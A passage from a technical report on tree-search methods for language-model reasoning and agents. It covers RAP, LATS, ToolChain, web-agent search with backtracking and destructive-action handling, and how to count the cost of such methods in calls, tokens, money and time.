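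Each step earns a reward, which can combine several signals:

- the probability that the model assigns to the action;
- the share of repeated samples that agree on the next state;
- the probability of the token "Yes" when a prompt asks whether the step is correct;
- a rule written for the task.

For Blocksworld, Hao and colleagues used the first signal and a rule that counts how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state meets.

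### Choosing which branch to try next

RAP decides where to search with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method behind AlphaGo. Unlike beam search, MCTS never drops a state for good, and it updates its estimate of each branch after every attempt that passes through it. At a state s, it picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the estimated reward for taking action a in state s, based on the search's attempts so far. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The first term is larger for actions that have done well, and the second is larger for actions that the search has rarely tried.

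Suppose that the search has visited a state 10 times and that c = 1. One action has a mean reward of 0.6 over 8 tries, and another has 0.4 over 2 tries.

- First action: 0.6 + √(2.30 / 8) = 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14
- Second action: 0.4 + √(2.30 / 2) = 0.4 + 1.07 = 1.47

The search tries the second action, despite its lower mean. If that action keeps returning 0.4, its score drops with every try, and after three more tries the first action again has the higher score, 1.17 to 1.12. A smaller c makes the search explore less. With c = 0.3, the original scores would have been 0.76 and 0.72, and the search would have chosen the first action.

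### What RAP gained

The main Blocksworld test used LLaMA-33B, an open model from 2023, on 201 problems with at most five blocks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, grouped by the minimum number of moves required.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Any of ten chains of thought correct | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| Chain of thought, GPT-4 | 50 | 63 | 40 |
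| RAP, 10 iterations | 100 | 86 | 26 |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 100 | 88 | 42 |

With 20 iterations, RAP solved 64% of all the problems, a third more than the much stronger GPT-4 solved with a chain of thought. Some of that gain comes from knowledge that Hao and colleagues built into RAP, which offered the model only legal moves and rewarded it for goal conditions already met. The chain of thought had neither aid. When the examples in the prompt came from problems of any length, Llama-2 70B solved 51% of the full set of 602 problems with ten iterations of RAP and 5% with a chain of thought. RAP solved 9% of the problems that need 12 moves.

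RAP's advantage was much smaller on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems. Ten iterations of RAP scored 48.6%, and a vote over ten chains of thought scored 46.8%. Combining the answers from all ten iterations raised RAP to 51.6%. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, RAP answered 94.2% of cases correctly, compared with 89.8% for a vote over 20 chains. It produced a fully correct proof in 78.8% of cases, compared with 64.8% for a single chain.

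This kind of search depends on how accurately the language model predicts states, and a model can predict the positions of five blocks far better than an unfamiliar shop's delivery charge.

### Trying the action: language agent tree search

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the predicted states with real ones. In language agent tree search (LATS), each node contains the task and all the actions and observations so far, as in ReAct. The search repeats six operations, shown here for the shopping agent that must find a metal desk lamp for under $40 including delivery.

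1. Selection. Starting from the root, the program applies the rule above at each level until it reaches a node that has no children yet.
2. Expansion. The model samples n actions, usually five, such as open[A], open[C] and search[steel lamp]. The program executes each one and stores the observation in a new node.
3. Evaluation. Each new node gets a value V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s). LM(s) is a score that the model gives after reasoning about the attempt so far, including the latest observation. SC(s) is higher for actions that the model sampled more often. The weight λ was 0.5 for question answering and 0.8 for programming and shopping.
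4. Simulation. The program continues from the most promising new node, sampling and scoring actions at each step, until the attempt ends. Here it might end with buy[A].
5. Backpropagation. The environment returns a reward r, and every node on the path updates its average: V ← (V · (N − 1) + r) / N, where N includes the latest visit. If a node had an average of 0.4 after two visits and the third earns 1, its new average is 0.6.
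6. Reflection. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong, for instance that delivery took lamp A over the limit. The program adds the note to later prompts, both for choosing actions and for scoring them.

The search stops when an attempt succeeds or after k attempts. In this example, the agent learned about the delivery charge by buying the wrong lamp. That mistake does no harm in WebShop, the simulated store that Zhou and colleagues used, because a purchase produces a score and the agent can start again.

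### Results against simpler methods

Zhou and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5, a model that is now obsolete. The number of attempts and the feedback differed from task to task.

The experiments on HotpotQA, where questions draw on several Wikipedia pages, used 100 questions and allowed 50 attempts at each. After each answer, the environment revealed whether it was correct, which a deployed agent would rarely find out. For HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, the search ran for eight iterations with five programs in each. Each node was a complete program, so there was nothing to simulate, and the feedback came from tests the model had written. Only the program with the highest value was run on the real tests. The WebShop experiments used 50 shopping instructions with 30 attempts at each, and the store scored each purchase.

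Reflexion, an earlier method included in the comparison, retries a task using written notes on its failures but does not search a tree. WebShop's score is the average percentage of requested attributes that purchases met, and its success rate counts only purchases that met all of them.

| Method | HotpotQA | HumanEval | MBPP | WebShop score | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 34 | 46.9 | 54.9 | – | – |
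| ReAct | 32 | 56.9 | 67.0 | 53.8 | 28 |
| ReAct, best of k | 38 | – | – | 59.1 | 32 |
| Reflexion | 51 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 64.2 | 35 |
| ToT | 55 | 54.4 | 65.8 | – | – |
| RAP | 60 | 63.1 | 71.4 | – | – |
| LATS | 63 | 83.8 | 81.1 | 75.9 | 38 |

The programming results are the most convincing, since LATS searched without access to the real tests and still led Reflexion by 11 to 16 points. The lead shrank with GPT-4, a better model, which scored 80.1% on HumanEval with a direct prompt, 91.0% with Reflexion and 92.7% with LATS, a difference of about three problems between the two methods. In WebShop, LATS chose noticeably better products than Reflexion but fully succeeded on only one or two more instructions out of 50. A model fine-tuned for web navigation succeeded on 45% of instructions.

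On HotpotQA, ToT and RAP did worse with access to Wikipedia than without it. Their scores fell from those in the table to 39% and 54% with ReAct-style lookups. LATS scored 62% without lookups and 63% with them, and reached 71% when it used lookups only after failing without them. Zhou and colleagues take these results as evidence that a search method designed for thoughts doesn't transfer easily to actions. Their 39% for ToT may be too low, however, because another comparison in the paper gives 39% for 30 attempts and 49% for 50.

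ReAct still scored lower than LATS when it was sampled repeatedly. It reached 42% with 250 attempts per question, equal to LATS's 50 attempts times its five actions per step, while LATS reached 63%. LATS's score fell to 58% without reflection, to 42% with depth-first search in place of MCTS, and to 37% without the model's own scores. The search therefore relied heavily on the model's ability to judge unfinished attempts.

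### Planning a series of tool calls with A*

Simulation makes MCTS slow because the model has to finish an attempt before the search gets a result. *ToolChain* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a method modelled on A* that looks only one step ahead. Each node is a call to an outside function, such as a search for train tickets. The program always expands the node with the lowest f(n) = g(n) + h(n), and executes the calls only when it has a complete plan.

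The path cost g is the sum of each call's cost, (1 − m)^α · (1 − q)^(1 − α), where q is the share of the model's samples that proposed the call, m measures how closely the plan so far resembles a stored plan that worked, and α sets their relative weight. With α = 0.5 and m = 0.5, a call proposed in four out of five samples has a cost of √(0.5 · 0.2) = 0.32, and a call proposed in one out of five has a cost of √(0.5 · 0.8) = 0.63. To compute h, the model writes out an imagined remainder of the plan. The value of h is lower when the current call comes later in that plan and when similar calls come later in the stored plans. This h may not be admissible, so A*'s guarantee doesn't hold here either.

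These are average success rates in percent on four kinds of task from ToolBench: finding homes, booking trips, editing spreadsheets and doing simulated household chores.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 59.2 | 70.0 |
| ReAct | 59.3 | 69.6 |
| ToT, breadth-first | 59.9 | 69.3 |
| MCTS, as in RAP | 64.8 | 72.1 |
| ToolChain | 68.5 | 74.7 |

ToT did no better here than asking for the plan directly. With GPT-3.5, ToolChain ran 37% faster than breadth-first ToT and more than four times as fast as MCTS. Accuracy is harder to compare because ToolChain uses a collection of stored plans that the other methods lack, which begins with worked examples and grows during the test as plans succeed. ToolChain's average with GPT-3.5 fell to 65.5% when Zhuang and colleagues removed the stored plans from g, and to 65.0% when they removed them from h. Both figures are barely above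 the 64.8% for MCTS, so the evidence that ToolChain is faster is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

### Searching through live web pages

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) ran a best-first search on working copies of real websites. The tasks came from WebArena and VisualWebArena, where agents also need to understand images. At each page, the model writes 20 replies, and the program executes the five most common actions. An evaluator prompt then scores a page 1 for success, 0.5 for progress towards it or 0 for failure, and the program averages 20 such scores. It expands the most promising page first, up to 20 pages and five steps deep, and then moves the agent to the best page it found. Unlike the HotpotQA set-up, this one gives the evaluator no information about whether an answer is correct.

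With GPT-4o, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. Llama-3-70B, a weaker model, gained more on VisualWebArena (7.6% to 16.7%) but less on WebArena (7.6% to 10.1%). All of these agents were limited to five actions per task. Giving GPT-4o 30 actions without search raised its VisualWebArena success rate to only 19.8%, so allowing longer attempts helped much less than comparing alternatives.

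Most of the benefit came from looking one step ahead. On a sample of 200 tasks, GPT-4o solved 24.5% without search, 32.0% when it compared five actions one step ahead, and 37.0% when it searched to the full depth of five steps. Tree of thoughts showed a similar pattern in the Game of 24, where keeping only one state achieved much of the gain. Koh and colleagues also had the model make several complete attempts and used the same evaluator to choose among them. The success rate levelled off at 30% after about seven attempts, whereas a search limited to five pages reached 32.0% with roughly the compute of five attempts.

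An agent that uses the full search can need up to 20 times as many model calls as one without it. Better engineering also achieved more than search in these tests. AgentOccam, an agent with redesigned inputs and no tree search, scored 43.1% on WebArena. Koh and colleagues reply that search could be combined with such improvements.

### How designs differ now

Researchers have since adapted tree search to many kinds of task. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems and compares what a node contains, how they evaluate each node and how they pass values back up the tree. In the survey, a rollout is one pass of the search through the tree.

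| Task | Node | Evaluation | Value passed back | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, logic | reasoning so far, or a whole solution | trained scorer of steps, or self-revision | average or sum | 16–128 |
| Code | whole function or block | running tests | maximum | 16–64 |
| Looking up documents | lookup, then reasoning | scores for steps and outcome | minimum | – |
| Agents | state and action | success plus partial credit | maximum of averages | 20–50 |

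Taking the maximum score suits code, because one program that passes the tests is enough. Averaging reduces noise when scores are unreliable. Taking the minimum suits document lookup, where a single wrong source can make the answer wrong. When each node is a complete solution, each branch revises that solution instead of adding a step to a partial answer.

In their survey, Wei and colleagues recommend methods like ToT when time is short or the evaluator's scores are well calibrated. They prefer MCTS when rewards arrive only at the end or early scores are misleading. They advise against tree search when the evaluator's scores have little to do with correctness, the task is short or easy, or checking takes up most of the compute. In those cases, a small vote or a re-ranking of complete answers is often better.

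This formal account of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) treats the growing text as the environment and assumes that each action leads to exactly one next state. That fits a mathematical proof, but in an online shop another customer may buy the last lamp between two visits to its page, so the same action can have different results.

### What an agent can undo

MCTS needs to return to earlier states. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is rarely a problem for language models, because a program can restore any earlier step by pasting the old text back into the prompt. They say this works for programming, WebShop, text games and tool use. However, this restores only the context. Their examples work because the environment can also be reset. A program can restart a game, run code again from a saved copy, or reload a simulated store.

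Some search systems now save copies of the environment. In *TreeFlex* (2026), each node stores the model's context and a snapshot of its environment, such as a code repository, so returning to a node restores both. The model picks which node to continue from, and it is trained to judge when to go deeper and when to try something else. Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo effects outside it, such as an email sent by the agent's code.

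*Clearing the Fog* (2026) shows that an agent can return to an earlier point in its search record without undoing its actions in the environment. In WebShop, the agent clicks a back button to return to an earlier page, and its search record moves back too. The database and science-simulation tasks have no single action that restores an earlier situation, so the program moves a pointer in the record and shows the model only the path to that point. This removes failed attempts from the prompt, but it would not restore a deleted row.

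Returning to an earlier state is harder on real websites. Koh and colleagues had their program reset the whole site and replay every action up to the chosen page, because the browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position. An ordinary user can't reset someone else's website. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) applies depth-first search to graphical interfaces and backtracks to the nearest earlier page that still has untried options. However, its formal model also assumes that an action on a given page always has the same result.

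*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a search method for sites where neither resetting nor replaying is safe. Before a click, simple rules flag it as possibly destructive if it presses a button, unless the label is something like "back" or "search". After the click, the program checks the network traffic for requests that submit or delete data rather than only fetch it, since these probably changed something on the server. If it finds one, it declares all earlier pages invalid and makes the current page the new root of the tree. This second check confirmed only about 37% of the flagged actions as destructive. It is more precise than the first check, but it happens too late to prevent the damage.

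To go back, the program opens a second browser tab, jumps to the nearest page it can reach by its address, and repeats the few remaining steps. It compares each page with a stored copy and gives up if they differ, leaving the original tab untouched. On a site that changes constantly, every attempt may fail, in which case the program just takes one action after another without going back.

Dihan and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a GPT-4o agent and tested each version on 155 WebArena tasks.

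| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| ReAct, one action at a time | 47.7% |
| With a filter for invalid actions | 53.6% |
| With several varied candidate actions | 54.8% |
| With plain tree search | 51.6% |
| With handling of destructive actions, and saved addresses | 51.6% |
| With a selection rule that weighs safety and progress | 58.7% |
| With backtracking in a second tab | 60.0% |

Adding a plain tree search reduced the number of tasks solved by five. With the later parts added, the system solved eight more tasks than the best version without a tree. Better handling of single actions had already added nine. On all 812 WebArena tasks, the full system solved 54.6%, compared with 19.2% for the search by Koh and colleagues. Much of that difference must come from the underlying agent, since ReAct alone solved nearly half of the smaller set.

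The selection rule tries safe actions before destructive ones. The shopping agent therefore opens the pages for lamps A and C and reads their delivery charges before buying either. Once only purchases remain, the agent can't try several and compare the results. The program keeps the destructive action with the highest score and drops the others, so it chooses between buy[A] and buy[C] using scores assigned before the agent has bought anything.

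## How the cost of a reasoning method is counted

In the web experiments by Koh and colleagues, a full tree search could need 20 times as many model calls as an agent that acted directly. Whether the extra success is worth it depends partly on which measure one uses, such as output tokens, money or time. A method can use few output tokens but still cost a lot of money, or cost little but be too slow to use.

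### Five measures

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compares reasoning methods by model calls, tokens and money. Comparing methods for agents also requires measuring elapsed time and environment steps.

The number of model calls is the easiest measure to estimate, because a designer can often work it out before a run. Wang and colleagues count every sampled output as a separate call, even when one request asks for several. But calls differ greatly in size, and one that returns the label "sure" counts the same as one that returns a page of reasoning.

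Counting tokens takes into account the length of the prompt (input tokens, n_in) and of the text the model writes (output tokens, n_out). Wang and colleagues prefer the total, n_in + n_out, because it doesn't depend on any company's prices. The total doesn't show that output tokens take longer to process, since a model can process the prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write its output one token at a time.

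The formula for money gives each kind of token its own price:

cost = a₁ · n_in + a₂ · n_out

Many providers also charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed. OpenAI multiplies the numbers of input, cached input and output tokens by their separate rates and adds the results. *When LLMs Develop Languages (2026)* converts the same total into the number of output tokens that would cost as much. If an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token and a cached input token costs a hundredth as much, then 5,000 input tokens or 100,000 cached ones count as 1,000 output tokens.

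Elapsed time depends on the hardware and on how many calls must wait for earlier ones to finish. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) points out that the time taken for the same number of tokens can also vary with how the server groups requests and reuses earlier computation.

Environment steps are the actions an agent carries out. In the search by Koh and colleagues, every return to an earlier web page added environment steps and time but no model calls. A step can also cost money, as when the shopping agent buys a lamp.

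### Caching and parallel calls

An agent's input tokens add up quickly because each prompt repeats the record of earlier steps. If the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 500, the twentieth prompt has 11,500 tokens and the twenty prompts together have 135,000.

Prompt caching removes most of this cost. When a prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the provider reuses its earlier computation for that part. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), this cuts the price of the repeated tokens to about a tenth and can cut the delay by up to 80%. In the example, only 11,500 of the 135,000 tokens are new. TrustList's software directory page *GPT-6.2 Sol* lists prices for OpenAI's everyday model for coding and agents. A million input tokens cost $2 normally, $2.50 when the provider stores them for later use, and $0.10 when they come from the cache. At those prices,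 caching lowers the agent's input bill from 27 cents to about 4 cents.

Real agents reuse even more of their input. *TraceLab* (2026) found that two coding agents, Claude and Codex, got about 96% of their prompt tokens from the cache. The share was 97.5% for steps that followed a tool's result and 84.4% for steps that followed a message from the user, who can take so long to reply that the provider has already deleted the stored prompt.

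Branches of a search tree can share cached text too. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024) describes a system in which independent branches share one stored prompt, and a branch that grows out of another reuses the longest beginning the two have in common. Sharing saves less computation when prompts give the current position without the steps that led to it. In the Game of 24, each tree of thoughts (ToT) prompt contains instructions, examples and the remaining numbers, so the prompts have only the instructions and examples in common.

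Parallel calls mainly save time. A program can request 100 independent chains of thought at once and wait for the slowest. A beam search has to wait at every level, first for the new thoughts and then for their scores. Standard Monte Carlo tree search waits after every attempt, because the result helps determine which branch to try next. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) therefore weigh both tokens and time when choosing between best of n and beam search for each question.

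The effects on each measure are as follows.

| Measure | Prompt caching | Parallel calls |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | no change | no change |
| Tokens | same number, some at a lower price | less billed input if samples share a request |
| Money | lower | lower if samples share a request |
| Elapsed time | lower | much lower if the calls are independent |
| Environment steps | no change | no change |

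Running a single call on more processors helps less. In *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025), spreading a 14-billion-parameter model over four processors made it only 1.7 times as fast on average. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ran more slowly on several processors than on one.

### Counting the calls in a tree search

A designer can estimate the calls in a breadth-first ToT run from four numbers: the number of steps T, the number of states kept b, the number of candidates per state k, and the number of times r that the model scores each candidate. The search expands one state at the first level and b at each later level, so it expands E = 1 + (T − 1) · b states in all. If the generator lists all the candidates for a state in one call, then

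calls = E + E · k · r + 1

The terms count the calls used to propose thoughts, score them and write the final answer. If the generator samples each candidate separately, the first term becomes E · k.

The Game of 24 experiments used T = 3, b = 5 and r = 3. The number of candidates varied, but eight is a reasonable guess, which gives E = 11 and a total of 11 + 264 + 1 = 276 calls. The actual total would be somewhat lower because two remaining numbers allow at most six different equations. Scoring accounts for about 96% of the calls. Getting all three scores for a state in one request reduces the total to about 100 requests, close to the 109 calls that Sel and colleagues reported for ToT.

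The formula also shows how each setting affects the number of calls. Keeping one state instead of five reduces the estimate from 276 calls to 76, but in the original tests this lowered the success rate from 74% to 45%. Keeping five states but scoring each candidate once instead of three times reduces the estimate from 276 to 100. Even if all the calls in a round run in parallel, the search takes seven rounds, two at each level and one for the answer.

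### The original bill

Yao and colleagues gave the average tokens and cost per puzzle for three methods. At the time, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. The last column below was calculated for this report by applying these prices to their token counts.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Reported cost | Recalculated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 direct answers | 1.0k | 1.8k | $0.13 | $0.14 |
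| Best of 100 chains of thought | 2.2k | 6.7k | $0.47 | $0.47 |
| ToT | 1.4k | 5.5k | $0.74 | $0.37 |

The token counts for direct answers and chains of thought match their reported costs, allowing for rounding, but those for ToT give only half the reported cost. With 5.5k output tokens, a cost of $0.74 would require (0.74 − 0.33) / 0.03 = 13.7 thousand input tokens, so the 1.4k may be a misprint for 14k. Over about 100 requests, 1.4k input tokens would also leave only 14 per prompt, too few for one that contains a solved example. Adding 13.7k and 5.5k gives 19.2k, the total that Azarmehr and colleagues gave for ToT.

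With that correction, the comparison between ToT and 100 chains of thought depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure, per puzzle | 100 chains of thought | ToT |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 6.7k | 5.5k |
| All tokens | 8.9k | 19.2k |
| Money, at 2023 prices | $0.47 | $0.74 |
| Model calls | 100 | about 276 |
| Rounds that must follow one another | 1 | 7 |

When discussing cost, Yao and colleagues emphasized output tokens, the only one of these measures that is lower for ToT. They also estimated that ToT can use 5 to 100 times as many output tokens as a single chain of thought, depending on the task and settings. In creative writing, it used about five times as many. They suggested saving tokens by stopping the search as soon as it finds a solution.

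Billing rules can reverse the cost ranking again. The 100 chains used 2.2k input tokens, or 22 per chain, so they must have shared prompts that the provider billed only once. If the provider had billed a separate prompt of, say, 300 tokens for each chain, the 100 chains would have cost about $1.30, well above ToT's $0.74.

The cost of ToT also varies between runs. When Wang and colleagues reran it on the same 100 puzzles at the same prices, they paid $159.87, or about $1.60 per puzzle. They used a later version of GPT-4, which may explain part of the difference.

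### What the same run costs now

Token prices have fallen considerably since 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists GPT-6 Astra, a top model, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, costs $2 and $10. The table below gives the cost per puzzle in cents, using the original token counts, with 13.7k input tokens for ToT and no caching.

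| Method | GPT-4 in 2023 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 direct answers | 13 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 47 | 36 | 7.1 | 0.36 |
| ToT | 74 | 41 | 8.2 | 0.41 |

In 2023, tree of thoughts cost 57% more than sampling 100 chains of thought. It now costs about 15% more, because most of its tokens are input, and an output token now costs five times as much as an input token, up from twice as much in 2023.

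A real run today would probably cost more than the figure in the table. When GPT-4 scored a state, it tried a few sums before giving a label, but its output averaged only about 20 tokens per call. Current models may reason at greater length, and TrustList notes that users can't turn off reasoning in GPT-6.2. An extra 200 tokens of reasoning in each of 276 calls would add about 55,000 output tokens. On GPT-6.2 Sol, that would raise the cost per puzzle from 8 cents to 63 cents.

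OpenAI also charges by speed. Calls sent in a batch cost half the standard price, and a fast mode costs double. The batch discount suits 100 independent chains, which can all go into one batch, better than a tree search, which would have to wait for seven batches in turn.

### When measures disagree

The ratio between input and output token prices can determine which of two methods is cheaper. *Thinking Before You Speak* (2025) compares its prompting method, TBYS, with a vote over five chains of thought on the MATH-500 problems. Both scored 61%. TBYS used about 18,200 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per problem, while the vote used about 13,300 and 2,200. The vote used fewer tokens in total, but TBYS used fewer output tokens and finished in about half the time.

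TBYS costs less than the vote when an output token costs more than about four times as much as an input token. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, the vote would have been about 12% cheaper. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, TBYS is about 5% cheaper, and if all the input came from the cache, TBYS would cost half as much as the vote.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how much a ranking of models by efficiency depends on the measure used. It compared rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Counting all tokens instead of only output tokens hardly changed the order, with correlations of 0.987 or more on three benchmarks. Replacing tokens with elapsed time gave a correlation of 0.90 on one set of logic problems but 0.27 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Replacing tokens with processor hours gave a correlation of 0.33 on another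 benchmark.

Those rankings compare different models, and a large model takes longer to write each token than a small one. Output tokens should be a better guide to time when every method uses the same model, and in the TBYS tests, time and output tokens rose together. Even then, the number of tokens doesn't show how many rounds of a search must run one after another.

### Compute-equivalent gain

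Comparing costs is only half the problem, because gains on different benchmarks are also hard to compare. Ten more points on a math test may be harder to achieve than ten more points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express such gains in a common unit, the amount of extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. They calculate this compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

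1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the method.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the method.
3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that scores p* without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One estimate of the gain from few-shot prompting uses published results for GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. A version with 6.7 billion parameters scored higher with examples than the 175-billion-parameter version without them. Both versions were trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one took about 175 / 6.7 = 26 times as much compute to train. Adding examples therefore helped the smaller model more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. On two other benchmarks, the gain was equivalent to only about a 2-fold increase.

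These are some of their estimates, all for models from 2023 or earlier. The last column shows how many times more compute the model uses per task with the method than without it.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | above 26 on SuperGLUE | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | about 9 or more on several benchmarks | up to 10 times |
| Trained verifier ranking 100 answers | above 26 on math problems | 200 times |
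| ToT | too little data | about 100 times |
| Language agent tree search (LATS) | above 10 on HumanEval | about 80 times |

The figure for LATS comes from comparing GPT-3.5 using the search with GPT-4 using a few-shot prompt on short programming problems. GPT-3.5 scored higher, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train, though OpenAI hadn't published the training compute for either model. They estimated that LATS used 80 times the compute per task, assuming eight levels of search, five programs at each level and two model calls per program. For ToT, they counted about 70 nodes in the Game of 24, with four calls each. Because each of those 280 calls is shorter than a full chain of thought, they put the total at roughly 100 times the compute.

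The estimate of how much training compute a reasoning method is worth depends greatly on how much additional training raises the benchmark score. On HotpotQA, LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct, while GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with a direct prompt. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the 39-point gain is worth 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the compute. If a tenfold increase added only 5 points, the same gain would be worth about 60 million times the compute. Davidson and colleagues call their figure of 400 very uncertain because it rests on two data points, and they warn that a high estimate may only mean that more training does little for that benchmark.

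They ran no experiments of their own and list several other problems. Researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their method does well. The gain can vary with model size. Google's largest PaLM model was trained on too little data for its size, which made chain of thought look better by comparison. When they repeated the estimate with newer models and different benchmarks, the gain from chain of thought was only 1.2 to 2 times on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate was meaningless.

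The measure also doesn't work when a model can't do the task at all without the method, as when an agent needs a web browser, because no amount of training compute would produce the same score. A gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a method as useful as five times the training compute, since training usually improves many abilities at once.

Unlike training, which developers pay for once, a search costs users money every time they run it. Davidson and colleagues point out that the cost per task matters little to someone trying to show that a model can do something, but much more to a company running it for many customers.

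### The budget allowed and the budget used

Many studies compare methods' scores under the same token limit. This accounts fairly for token use only if the methods use similar shares of the limit. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of tree search on MATH500 and GSM8K, using two small Llama models and limits of 3,000 to 10,000 output tokens per problem.

DPTS, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, used about 4,000 tokens at the lowest limit and 8,000 to 9,000 at the highest. It could exceed the limit because the program checked the total only after each batch of calls. SSDP, which merges branches that seem to express the same idea, used about 2,000 tokens regardless of the limit. In a comparison at a limit of 10,000 tokens, DPTS would therefore use more than four times as many tokens as SSDP.

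The table shows the percentage of problems on which each search produced any finished answer, right or wrong.

| Problems and model size | DPTS, 3k limit | DPTS, 10k limit | SSDP, 3k limit | SSDP, 10k limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 3 billion | 29.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 81.8 |
| MATH500, 8 billion | 26.0 | 68.8 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K, 3 billion | 50.0 | 69.7 | 42.7 | 41.7 |
| GSM8K, 8 billion | 67.4 | 99.2 | 94.2 | 93.6 |

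DPTS is less accurate at low limits because its estimates of each branch are unreliable until it has made enough attempts. With the smaller model on MATH500, its accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.5% as the limit increased. SSDP can run out of branches because it merges any two that score above 0.75 on a measure of similarity and permanently discards one branch's unexplored continuations. With the smaller model on GSM8K, this happened on 1,308 of 1,319 problems at the lowest limit, and SSDP's accuracy stayed at around 24% as the limit increased. Mahila and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents different ideas too similarly for a fixed threshold to separate them.

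They conclude that a larger budget can't help SSDP once it has run out of branches. That fits the GSM8K results, but on MATH500 SSDP finished noticeably more problems at the higher limits. Its average token use stayed flat there, which suggests that a minority of harder problems needed the extra tokens.

A search can also adapt to how many tokens it has left. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, designed a Monte Carlo tree search that explores widely at first and concentrates on finishing answers as its tokens run out. On mathematics and physics problems, it did better than searches that use the token budget only to decide when to stop.

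### Searching with a fixed number of calls

Levin tree search suits small computing budgets because it needs no scoring calls. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* proves that the search expands at most d/π nodes before reaching a finished answer, where d is the depth and π the probability of the finished answer with the lowest d/π in the sampled tree. If each expansion samples up to three thoughts, the model generates at most 3d/π thoughts.

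If an answer is four thoughts deep and each thought has a probability of 0.5, d/π is 4 / 0.0625 = 64, so the search generates at most 192 thoughts. If each thought has a probability of 0.2, the limit rises to 7,500. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the model gives some answer a fairly high probability. It also applies to any finished answer, including a wrong one.

Pendurkar and Sharon compared Levin tree search with depth-first search. They set a budget in thoughts and counted a thought twice if the model also had to score it. When the budget was large enough for depth-first search to finish every problem, Levin tree search did at least as well on every task with every model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Levin tree search solved 70.4% of the PrOntoQA logic puzzles, and depth-first search solved 49.0%. Both methods solved 47% of the problems that involved sorting short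 lists of numbers.

Counting a score as a whole thought probably favours Levin tree search, because a score can be a single word. However, limiting elapsed time instead gave similar results, and that measure doesn't depend on how scores are counted. Depth-first search did slightly better at a few intermediate budgets, since it follows one path deep from the start and can finish sooner when its early choices are right.

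The best settings also depended on the time allowed. On four-move Blocksworld problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, a temperature of 0.01 in the search rule made the program favor the most likely thoughts strongly. At that temperature, it solved 4.5% of problems in 5 seconds and about 8.5% in 20 seconds. At temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5, it solved fewer than 4% in 5 seconds but 10.5% to 12% in 20 seconds.

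## The case for plain prompts and repeated sampling

A tree search can make about 276 model calls on a single Game of 24 puzzle, while a chain of thought takes one. If the search solves more puzzles, the reason could be the tree or the extra calls. Sceptics of structured search argue that a method should be judged only by its gain over a simple baseline that uses as much compute, usually self-consistency or best of n.

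### Comparing methods at equal budgets

Wang and colleagues applied this rule in "Reasoning in Token Economies", with self-consistency as the baseline. They compared it with these methods:

- multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again;
- Reflexion, with its written notes on failures;
- plan-and-solve prompting, in which the model writes a plan first;
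- least-to-most prompting, in which the model splits the question into simpler ones;
- progressive-hint prompting, which gives the model its earlier answers as hints;
- tree of thoughts (ToT), which they tested only on the Game of 24.

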